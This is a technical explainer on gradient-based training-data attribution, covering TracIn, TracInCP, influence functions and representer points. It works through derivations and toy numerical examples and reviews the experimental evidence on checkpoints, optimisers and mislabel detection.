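# Gradient-similarity methods for training-data attribution: TracIn, representer points and related scores

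## What do gradient-based attribution scores compare?

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to the model's behaviour on one chosen example. Engineers use the scores to look for wrong labels and to trace a bad prediction back to the data behind it. The most direct way to score a training example is to delete it, train again, and see what changes. Scoring all n examples in a training set this way takes n + 1 training runs (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*), and for a large neural network even one extra run can take too much compute. Gradient-based methods avoid retraining by computing how each example would change the model's parameters, then comparing the change from a training example with the change from the example to be explained.

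Most of the formulas come from three methods. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions, an old tool from robust statistics, to modern machine learning. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced representer points, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn.

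### One step of training

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, collected in a vector θ. An example z consists of an input x and a correct answer y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z, so smaller is better. The per-example gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) has one entry for each parameter, the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, and it points in the direction along which the loss on z rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters the other way:

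θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Training software periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. The test example, z′, is the example to be explained, although it need not come from a test set.

Two gradients can be compared by their dot product, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) call these scores Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*.

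The dot product matters because it predicts what a training step on one example does to the loss on another. For a short step, the change in the loss on z′ is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

ℓ(z′; θ_new) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

If the dot product is positive, a step on z lowers the loss on z′, and z is a proponent of z′. If it is negative, the step raises the loss and z is an opponent.

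For example, suppose a model with parameters θ = (1, 0) predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Training example A has input (1, 2) and answer 3. The model predicts 1, so the error is −2 and the gradient, which is the error times the input, is (−2, −4). The test example has input (2, 1) and answer 4. The model predicts 2, so the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−4, −2). The dot product of the two gradients is 8 + 8 = 16, and their cosine is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that a step on A will cut the test loss by 0.16, and the actual cut is 0.157. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted cut is 1.6 but the actual cut is only 1.28, because the formula is a linear approximation and the loss is curved.

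The learning rates used in practice are usually small enough for this to work quite well. Pruthi and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images, step by step, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978.

### What the Hessian adds

One step is not the whole of training, however. If a training example gets more weight and the model then trains on to a new optimum, the other examples push back. The influence function takes this into account. Add a small extra weight ε to the loss on z, find the parameters that minimise the new total, and ask how fast the test loss changes as ε grows from zero. The answer in Koh and Liang is

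I(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the parameters that minimise the average training loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. A negative I(z, z′) means that extra weight ε on z lowers the test loss, which makes z a proponent. Removing z means setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I(z, z′)/n, which is positive for a proponent. The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached the minimum. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition.

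Including the inverse Hessian in the score can change the ranking of training examples. Suppose the toy model has a second training example, B, with input (1, 0) and answer 6. Its gradient is (−5, 0) and its dot product with the test gradient is 20, so B outranks A. Also suppose that these gradients came from a fully trained model whose Hessian has 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The average loss then rises ten times as much for a move in the first parameter as for an equal move in the second. Inserting the inverse Hessian into the dot product divides the first coordinate's contribution by 10 and leaves the second's unchanged. A now scores 0.8 + 8 = 8.8, and B scores 2.

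Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Those points tightly constrain the parameter that B pulls on, but only loosely constrain one of the parameters that A pulls on, so A can change that one more. In a logistic regression that distinguishes images of 1s from images of 7s, they show that without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label counts as helpful. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. With the inverse Hessian, many images with the same label turn out to be harmful.

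### A loss term, a similarity, a loss term

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, observe that all three methods share one form:

score(x, x′) = L(x) · S(x, x′) · L(x′)

L(x) and L(x′) are loss terms for the training and test examples, and S(x, x′) is a similarity between the two examples. The form follows from the chain rule. Parameters affect the loss only through the model's output f, so a gradient is the product of ∂ℓ/∂f, how much the loss would change if the output changed, and ∇f, how much the output would change if the parameters changed. In the toy model the first factor is the error and the second is the input. A's score of 16 is therefore (−2) × 4 × (−2), where 4 is the dot product of the two inputs.

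| Method | Loss term, training example | Similarity | Loss term, test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | ∂ℓ/∂f at x | ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x′) | ∂ℓ/∂f at x′ |
| Representer points | −(1/2λn) ∂ℓ/∂f at x | a(x) · a(x′) | 1 |
| TracIn, at one checkpoint | ∂ℓ/∂f at x | ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) | ∂ℓ/∂f at x′ |

The table leaves out overall signs, which differ between papers. For example, the 2022 paper writes TracIn with a minus sign that isn't in the original definition. TracIn also multiplies each checkpoint's product by the learning rate and adds the results. When a model has several outputs, as a classifier does, the loss terms become vectors and the similarity becomes a matrix between them in the product.

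In the row for representer points, a(x) is the activation vector that enters the network's last layer, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in that layer. The test-side term is 1 because the method explains a logit, the raw score for a class before the network turns scores into probabilities, rather than the test example's loss. Yeh and colleagues therefore call training points that raise the logit excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory. Pruthi and colleagues note that excitatory points correspond to proponents and inhibitory points to opponents if the model classifies the test example correctly, and that the correspondence reverses if it does not.

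The decomposition separates two ways a training example can get a high score. The example may affect the model's output in a similar way to the test example, or the model may fit it badly. In a logistic classifier, the size of the loss term is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label, so an example the model has already learned has a loss term near zero, however similar it is to the test example.

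*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the same decomposition from a different starting point. In its version, the similarity includes a single matrix that describes how the parameters respond to a nudge from one training example. This matrix is the learning rate times the identity for one step of gradient descent, and the inverse Hessian when training continues to a new optimum.

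### The questions a score might answer

A user may want to know how each example changed the test loss during training. If each training step used one example, the change in test loss at that step would be due to that example, and an example's total would be the sum over the steps that used it. These totals would add up exactly to the change in test loss between the start and end of training. TracIn approximates them with gradient dot products. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this approach an "orthogonal perspective" because it holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters through time.

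Leave-one-out influence measures exactly how removing a training example z would change the test loss. It is the test loss of a model trained without z minus the test loss of the model trained with it. This can differ sharply from how much the test loss changed when training used z. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains copies or near copies. Each copy may have lowered the test loss whenever training used it, but deleting one is likely to change nothing because the model still trains on the others.

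Influence functions are meant to estimate leave-one-out influence, but they often do so poorly in deep networks. Bae and colleagues, whose 2022 analysis Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise, argue that influence functions instead estimate something narrower, the proximal Bregman response function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the effect of giving one example more weight while penalising changes in the model's other predictions and movement away from its trained parameters. Influence functions estimate this effect well.

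In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the effect of leaving an example out of one update while keeping the rest of the recorded run unchanged. They find that a formula's accuracy depends a good deal on which optimiser it assumes. Most derivations, including the one-step argument above, assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps. For GPT-2, a small language model, a formula that assumed plain gradient descent reached a rank correlation of 0.480 with the true effects at the lowest learning rate tested. A version that followed AdamW's actual updates reached 0.842.

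Finally, a user may only want to know which training examples the model treats as similar to a given input. Hanawa and colleagues use gradient scores to find such examples and show them to a person. If the model classifies an image as a cat, for instance, the explanation is the set of training images most similar to it. This explanation doesn't predict the effect of removing those images from the training set. The comparison also doesn't strictly require the model to have trained on the examples, since one can compute and compare gradients for new examples in the same way.

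These quantities can rank training examples differently, so a good approximation to one may not serve for the others. Li and colleagues compared them on images of clothing using logistic regression, a model simple enough that each quantity can be calculated accurately. The ranking of training examples by the exact effect of one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the inverse-Hessian response. Taking five steps instead of one changed the ranking little, but measuring the effect on a logit instead of the loss changed it significantly. Disagreement between TracIn and influence functions is therefore not by itself evidence that either is a poor approximation, and anyone testing either method has to specify which quantity they take as the truth.

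### Yardsticks

Several tests recur in the literature, and they do not all bear on the same question.

One test uses the scores to find mislabelled data. An example's self-influence is its score on its own loss, which for the gradient dot product is the squared gradient norm. Hammoudeh and Lowd equate self-influence with memorisation. A wrongly labelled example tends to be an outlier that strongly supports its own wrong label, so it should have high self-influence. Pruthi and colleagues corrupt 10% of the labels, rank the training set by self-influence, and count how many of the corrupted examples a person would find by checking the list from the top. This measures a practical use of the scores, but not whether the method links the right training examples to a *different* test example.

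Removing examples and retraining is more direct. In the 2022 paper, Yeh and colleagues delete the strongest proponents of a test example, retrain, and record the change in the model's prediction for the correct class. The prediction should fall after this deletion and rise if the strongest opponents are deleted instead. They repeat this for different numbers of deleted examples and average over several training runs, since predictions can differ between runs on identical data.

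The linear datamodeling score (LDS), defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), extends the idea to random subsets of the training data. It requires training many models, each on a random subset containing the same fraction of the training set. The attribution method predicts each model's output on a test example by adding up the scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. A value of 1 means that the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they carry no information about the order. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, which is still far too many for a large language model.

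The tests used by Hanawa and colleagues require no retraining on subsets. The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicts for the test example. The identical subclass test is harder. The experimenters randomly merge the original classes into two, train a model on the merged labels, and check whether the top-ranked example comes from the test example's original class. A third test compares the rankings from a trained network with those from a randomly initialised one. A score fails if the two rankings are nearly the same, because it then depends little on what the network learned. All three tests are minimum requirements for a believable explanation, and a score could pass them even if removing the top-ranked example would change nothing.

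## How does TracIn turn training checkpoints into influence scores?

TracIn scores a training example by how much it changed the test loss during one training run. Pruthi and colleagues start from an exact but impractical definition and approximate it in stages, each of which adds an assumption. The result is a sum of gradient dot products at a few saved checkpoints.

### The exact score

With one example per training step, the idealised score of z is the total drop in test loss over the steps that used z:

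TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(z′; θₜ) − ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁)]

Here θₜ is the parameters before step t, and proponents have positive scores.

Pruthi and colleagues prove as a lemma that these scores add up to the total drop in test loss, ℓ(z′; θ₀) − ℓ(z′; θ_T) for a run of T steps. Each step uses exactly one example, so the sum of all the scores counts each step's drop in loss once. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel, leaving only the losses at the start and end of training.

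The lemma holds for a loss of any shape, even if training has not converged. This is an advantage over influence functions, whose derivation requires a minimum. But the definition assumes one example per step, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call unrealistic because modern models train on batches of up to hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. Influence defined this way is also awkward to compute, because it requires measuring the test loss before and after every step. The test examples must therefore be chosen before training starts, or the run must be replayed for each new one.

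### From loss changes to gradients

Replacing each drop in test loss with its one-step approximation, the learning rate times the gradient dot product, gives TracIn:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

The sum again runs over the steps that used z. The approximation now assumes that the optimiser is plain gradient descent and that the steps are small, because the error in each term grows with the square of the learning rate.

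A two-step training run shows how large the error can be. The model predicts w · x, and its loss is half the squared prediction error. Its parameters w start at (0, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. The test example has input (1, 0.5) and answer 1, so the test loss starts at 0.5 and the test gradient at (−1, −0.5).

The first step uses example A, with input (1, 0) and answer 1. The model predicts 0, so A's gradient is (−1, 0). Its dot product with the test gradient is 1, and A's TracIn score is 0.1. The step moves w to (0.1, 0), which cuts the test loss to 0.405, an actual drop of 0.095.

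The second step uses example B, with input (1, 1) and answer 0. The model now predicts 0.1 for B, so B's gradient is (0.1, 0.1), while the test gradient has shrunk to (−0.9, −0.45). The dot product is −0.135 and B's score is −0.0135. The step moves w to (0.09, −0.01) and raises the test loss by 0.0136 to 0.4186, close to the increase of 0.0135 that the score estimates.

The true drops add up to 0.0814, exactly the fall in test loss over the run. The TracIn scores add up to 0.0865, about 6% too high.

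B is an opponent here only because the run used A first. At w = (0, 0), the model correctly predicts 0 for B, so B's gradient is zero, and B's score would have been zero if the run had used B first. A TracIn score is therefore specific to one run, and shuffling the same data differently can change it.

### Dividing a batch

When a step averages the gradients of b examples, the change in test loss belongs to the batch as a whole. Pruthi and colleagues see no obvious way to divide the exact change among the members. The first-order approximation offers one, because the dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. Each example in the batch gets its own term:

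(ηₜ / b) ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same division as TracIn using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player gets a weighted average of what that player adds to every possible group of the others. Here the players are the examples in a batch, and the payoff is the change in test loss. Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is its own term. TracIn's division is therefore the fair one by this standard, as long as the approximation holds. For single updates of GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the actual change in loss, and that a second-order version was within 4%.

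### From every step to a few checkpoints

TracIn still requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples each batch contained. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ)

Here the sum runs over checkpoints, θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint, and ηᵢ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it. Every training example gets a term at every checkpoint, whether or not a recent batch contained it. Removing the factor 1/b rescales all the scores equally if the batch size is constant.

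The derivation assumes that training uses each example exactly once between neighbouring checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant there. It also lets the gradients at a checkpoint stand in for the gradients at the earlier moment when the run actually used the example. In the two-step run, a single checkpoint saved after the step on B gives these scores:

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
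| True drop in test loss | 0.0950 | −0.0136 | 0.0814 |
| TracIn | 0.1000 | −0.0135 | 0.0865 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint at the end | 0.0833 | −0.0110 | 0.0723 |

Users rarely meet the once-per-interval assumption. Pruthi and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each full pass through the data and used every thirtieth one in their main experiment. They point out that only the approximate form of the lemma depends on the assumption. Without it, the scores can still rank examples, but they aren't reliable estimates of each example's share of the drop in test loss.

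With saved checkpoints, one can choose the test example long after training. TracIn requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint, and Pruthi and colleagues reduce the resources this takes with random projections and an algebraic shortcut for fully connected layers.

### Copies, and examples the model never saw

TracIn can give duplicate training examples different scores. If the two-step run had used A and then an exact copy of A, the original would score 0.1 and the copy 0.081, because both gradients would have shrunk by the second step. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in real runs, TracIn's scores for identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP gives both copies the same score because it evaluates them at the same checkpoints.

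Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement even on the idealised definition, because the order of the examples in any one run is arbitrary. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that TracInCP is closer to an example's *expected* influence over random orderings. Neither version splits the credit between copies of the same example. If a document appears ten times, TracInCP gives each copy the full score.

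Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the TracInCP score as an estimate of how z would have changed the test loss if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, TracInCP can also score examples from outside the training set, although those examples had no part in producing the checkpoints. This is useful for choosing new training data. For instance, *OptiSelect* (2026) describes a method that scores candidate examples before the update they would cause.

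TracInCP can score examples the model never trained on, so a high score is poor evidence that the model trained on an example. In the two-step run, the model trained on A but never on the test example. Yet at the final checkpoint, the test example scores 0.105 when treated as a training example, higher than A's 0.083.

### What the original experiments measured

Pruthi and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-56, on the correct labels. For 10% of the training images, they then replaced the label with the incorrect label to which the classifier gave the highest probability, and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Accuracy on the corrupted training set reached 99.6%, so the network had learned nearly all of the wrong labels too.

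When TracInCP used only the last layer, the top 20% of its self-influence ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images. For influence functions and representer points, also restricted to the last layer, the top 20% of each ranking contained less than 50%. Checking the top 10,000 images in TracInCP's ranking would catch more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 from checking 10,000 images at random. Correcting the errors found by TracInCP also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by either of the other methods.

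Self-influence depends only on gradient norms, so this result does not involve comparing different examples. In *Traceprop*, Nautival (2026) found that gradient attribution did no better than the gradient norm alone at detecting wrong labels. The two competing methods were also probably at a disadvantage, because both used a model from the end of training, when the network had already fitted the wrong labels, while TracInCP included checkpoints from before that point.

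On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues used a network of 240,000 parameters, small enough to compute TracIn at every training step and over all the layers. TracIn again found more of the wrong labels than the two other methods. The step-by-step version found them only somewhat faster than TracInCP, so using checkpoints lost little for this purpose. The comparison with influence functions is weaker here because the inverse-Hessian approximation used to compute them sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores.

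The correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual loss changes was also measured on this network, trained on correct labels. It compares each batch's total effect on each test image, so it does not test whether TracIn divides that total correctly among the examples in the batch.

To show that TracIn scales, Pruthi and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. They used checkpoints from epochs 30, 60 and 90 and compressed the last layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers per image. After filtering out misclassified training images, they looked at the top three proponents and opponents of five test images. Proponents mostly had the same label as the test image. Opponents were often things that might be confused with the test image's subject, such as castles for a church and French bulldogs for a Boston bull terrier, but the opponents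 of a chameleon included broccoli and jackfruit. The researchers also applied TracIn to encyclopedia articles and found a quirk in the data. The opponents of an article about a Spanish prime minister were articles about artists with political connections, including an Irish musician whose father was a politician. The researchers say they did not intend these demonstrations as an evaluation.

TracIn did badly in a later controlled test of whether it links predictions to the right training examples. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then asked the model about a fact and checked how many of its N source documents were among an attribution method's N highest-ranked documents. When the facts were invented functions that always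 return the same value, TracIn recovered less than 35% of the sources, however many documents stated each fact. When the facts were rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method recovered more than 32%. Keyword search did well on both. Most gradient methods shared TracIn's failure, so it isn't specific to TracIn's sum over checkpoints. Yu and colleagues found large improvements from changing the loss and how scores for single words are combined into a document score.

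### Choosing the checkpoints

Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from stretches of training where the loss falls steadily, and taking more of them where it falls faster. The loss fluctuates at the very start of training, and after convergence the gradients are so small that checkpoints add little.

The evidence on which checkpoints to use comes from an MNIST network, where TracInCP could be compared with TracIn computed at every step. For 100 test images, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the every-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, and choosing them where the loss was falling fast improved it more than spacing the same number evenly. The learning-rate weights mattered less, since weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

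The highest-scoring examples also change during training, which a score computed only from the final model cannot show. In CIFAR-10, the images with the highest self-influence included more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30, and more trucks at epoch 150. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learns to identify different classes at different times. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language-model pretraining. Early on, general text contributed a great deal whatever the test material, because it taught basic grammar and common knowledge. Later, text on the same subject as the test material contributed most.

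*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), a study of image generators, gives much the same advice about early and late checkpoints. It also reports that one checkpoint can dominate the others, because some training images have unusually large gradients at particular checkpoints. Including such a checkpoint made those images look influential for many different test images and obscured the influence measured at earlier checkpoints.

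### The single-checkpoint shortcut

Many users compute only one gradient dot product, at the final checkpoint. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, say this is because using several checkpoints adds overhead, and they call the one-checkpoint score GradDot. Other papers still call it TracIn. For example, the "TracIn" baseline in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses only the final model. When such a baseline loses a comparison, the loss may be due more to using a single checkpoint than to TracIn itself.

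In the two-step example, if training on A and B continues until the model fits both, w settles at (1, −1). Both training errors are then zero, so both gradients are zero, and A and B each score 0 at the final checkpoint. Yet the test loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, entirely because of training on A and B. Real networks seldom fit their data this exactly, but they show the same tendency. As Hammoudeh and Lowd note, highly influential examples can look uninfluential by the end of training, and methods that track the whole training run may still detect them.

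Isonuma and Titov compared TracIn and GradDot against retraining. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on two mixtures, each of four synthetic datasets, and measured each dataset's true influence on a test task by leaving it out and training again. In both mixtures, the most influential dataset had the same task and answer format as the test, and the second most influential had the same task in a different format. TracIn, with checkpoints every 128 steps of a 512-step run, swapped these two but otherwise got the order right both times. GradDot gave the same order as TracIn on one mixture, but on the other it ranked the most influential dataset third, below one with an irrelevant task and a different format. With four datasets per mixture, this is thin evidence that more checkpoints help, as expected. They did not make TracIn accurate, however, since it never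 ranked the most influential dataset first.

Saving gradients during training would avoid the choice, since training briefly produces each example's gradient anyway. Nautival's system records compressed per-example gradients during the ordinary training computation. When fine-tuning a small set of added weights, this increased training time by 2.6% for a language model with 1 billion parameters and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

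### Momentum and Adam

Momentum and Adam each break TracIn's assumption of plain gradient descent. With momentum, the optimiser moves along a running average of past gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, only a tenth of a new gradient's total contribution is applied immediately, and about 65% within ten steps. The lemma about the sum of the exact scores still holds, because the losses cancel in the same way. But the change in test loss at a given step comes mostly from earlier examples, so it makes no sense to credit it to the current batch.

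Adam also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. Parameters with large gradients therefore move less, relative to the others, than they would under plain gradient descent. On the first step, the division cancels the size of the gradient, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

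This can turn an opponent into a proponent. For the model at w = (0, 0) in the two-step run, a training example C with input (1, −3) and answer 1 has gradient (−1, 3). The dot product with the test gradient is −0.5, so TracIn gives C a score of −0.05. The negative sign is right for plain gradient descent, which moves w to (0.1, −0.3) and raises the test loss from 0.5 to 0.551. But Adam, at the same learning rate, moves w to (0.1, −0.1) and lowers the test loss to 0.451.

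The remedy follows from the derivation. The first-order approximation only needs to know how the parameters moved, so one can put the optimiser's actual update in place of the plain gradient step:

score(z, z′) = −Σ ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · Δₜ(z)

Here Δₜ(z) is the change the optimiser makes to the parameters in response to z. For plain gradient descent, this change is −ηₜ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ), and the formula reduces to TracIn. For C under Adam, the change is (0.1, −0.1) and the score is +0.05, close to the true drop of 0.049.

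Pruthi and colleagues recognised that the step-by-step formula would have to change for other optimisers, but they expected TracInCP to keep the same form. In one demonstration, they applied it to a network trained with Adam on Californian house prices. Later work has mostly adapted the formula to the optimiser instead. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) puts Adam's update into the TracIn formula to select fine-tuning data, and *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library for language models, can make the corresponding change for every optimiser in PyTorch that treats each parameter separately. This correction needs the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters, so a checkpoint that holds only the parameters is not enough.

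*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much accuracy is lost by assuming plain gradient descent when a model is trained with Adam. It compares scores with the actual change in loss after single Adam updates. Within one training run, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.84 with the true changes, and scores that followed Adam had a correlation above 0.99. The paper gives more prominence to a much lower correlation, 0.11, but that is between scores from a run trained with Adam and scores from another run trained with plain gradient descent. Two such runs produce different models, and the same example may have had a different effect in each, so 0.84 is the better measure of the error in the formula.

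An error of that size can still spoil a ranking. Ding and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and used part of a training passage, word for word, as the test example. Among about 1,000 training passages, the source passage ranked 166th on average under the plain formula and between 3rd and 4th under the Adam version. When the test passage was heavily reworded, the average ranks were 193 and 97. Computing the Adam scores while training GPT-2 slowed training by only about 5%.

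Deng and colleagues set their formulas a harder target than TracIn's, because the formulas must also track how later steps carry an example's effect to the end of training. Following AdamW's updates improved their results on other models as well as GPT-2. For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation with the true effects rose from 0.330 to 0.665. For a small image network at a high learning rate, it rose only from 0.015 to 0.090. Once the formulas accounted for AdamW, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, which gets worse with larger steps and with more steps between the example and the end of training. Near the end of the run, the AdamW version ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

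## How do representer points divide a prediction among training examples?

Representer points divide the finished model's output among the training examples, in shares that add up exactly to that output, whereas TracIn divides the drop in test loss over a training run. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that representer points need only the training data and full access to the model, with no checkpoints or second derivatives. But the method depends on a penalty on the weights of the network's last layer.

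### The theorem and its proof

Write the network's logits as f(x) = W a(x), where a(x) is the activation vector that enters the last layer and W is that layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. Yeh and colleagues consider training that minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights in W:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + λ‖W‖²

Their theorem holds at any stationary point, meaning any setting of the parameters at which the gradient of this total is zero. For every input x′,

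f(x′) = Σ αᵢ (a(xᵢ) · a(x′)), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂ℓ/∂f at xᵢ

The proof takes three lines. By the chain rule, the gradient of example i's loss with respect to W is (∂ℓ/∂f) a(xᵢ)ᵀ, and the gradient of the penalty is 2λW. At a stationary point the total is zero:

(1/n) Σ (∂ℓ/∂f at xᵢ) a(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W gives W = Σ αᵢ a(xᵢ)ᵀ, and multiplying both sides by a(x′) gives the theorem.

The loss doesn't have to be convex, and the earlier layers can have any form and weights, because the proof uses only the gradient with respect to W. The theorem covers a bias term only if we treat the bias as the weight on a constant activation and include it in the penalty.

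The penalty pulls W towards zero, and each example's remaining error pulls it back. The coefficient αᵢ measures the strength of example i's pull. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's α for class j is (1 − pⱼ)/(2λn) if the example is labelled j and −pⱼ/(2λn) otherwise, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives class j for that example.

The representer value of a training example is its whole term in the sum, αᵢ times the dot product of the activations. It is positive for excitatory examples and negative for inhibitory ones. In many networks the activations are never negative, so their dot products are never negative either. Every training example labelled j is then excitatory or neutral for class j, and every other example is inhibitory or neutral, so only the size of the value adds information beyond the label. A strongly inhibitory example resembles the test example and has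 a label other than j, but the model gives that training example a substantial probability of belonging to class j.

### Three training points

Suppose the last layer has two inputs and one output, and the loss is half the squared error. Then αᵢ is the target minus the output, divided by 2λn. With three training examples and λ = 1/6, 2λn is 1, so αᵢ equals the error remaining on example i after training. For the data below, the trained weights are W = (2, −1). The test example has activations (2, 1), so its output is 3.

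| Example | Activations | Target | Output | α | Representer value | Fall in test output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | (0, 1) | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The representer values add up to 3, as the theorem requires. A and B are excitatory and C is inhibitory.

The last column comes from deleting one example and retraining, with 2λn still equal to 1. The examples keep the same order as in the representer values, but the sizes differ. C's representer value is −2, yet removing C raises the output by only 0.4, because W readjusts to fit A and B. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) accordingly treats methods that decompose a prediction as a separate family from methods that estimate the effect of removing data.

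### Refitting a model that is already trained

Few networks are trained with exactly this penalty to an exact stationary point. For an existing model, Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze the earlier layers and refit the last one, starting from its original weights. The refit minimises the cross-entropy between the original model's probabilities and the new ones, plus λ‖W‖². This objective is convex in W. They also derive a suitable loss for layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, so the method can decompose hidden layers too.

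The refit has to be precise. If it stops while the gradient of the total is still some small matrix G, the algebra of the proof gives

W = Σ αᵢ a(xᵢ)ᵀ + G/2λ

The leftover term is not assigned to any training example. It is 500 times G when λ = 0.001, the value Yeh and colleagues used in one check. They recommend finishing training with a line search, which chooses the length of each step by trial, or with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the curvature.

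That check used VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The refit and the decomposition took less than a minute, and the correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the two models choose the same class. It is weaker evidence about the logits, which representer values divide, because logits can differ a good deal while the probabilities stay near 0 or 1.

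The refit also changes the meaning of αᵢ, which is now the original probability minus the refitted probability, divided by 2λn. The label no longer appears in the formula, so αᵢ measures how far the penalty keeps the new layer from matching the old one on example i, rather than how badly the model fits that example's label.

### Wrong labels, antelopes and running times

Yeh and colleagues tested label repair on two CIFAR-10 classes, automobiles and horses. They flipped 40% of the training labels, and a logistic regression trained on the result had a test accuracy of 0.55. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of |αᵢ|, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. On average over five random splits, checking in this order found as many wrong labels as using influence functions and led to higher test accuracy. They trained this model with the penalty from the start,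 so αᵢ did depend on the labels. But as with TracIn's results on mislabelled data, the ranking was made without comparing training examples with test examples.

The second experiment examined particular mistakes made by a ResNet-50 that the researchers had fine-tuned on photographs of animals. The model misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for the antelope class. Each contained antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels trained the model to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside larger animals, and they suggest cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image. This diagnosis is plausible, but confirming it would require correcting the four labels, retraining the model and checking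 whether the mistakes disappear.

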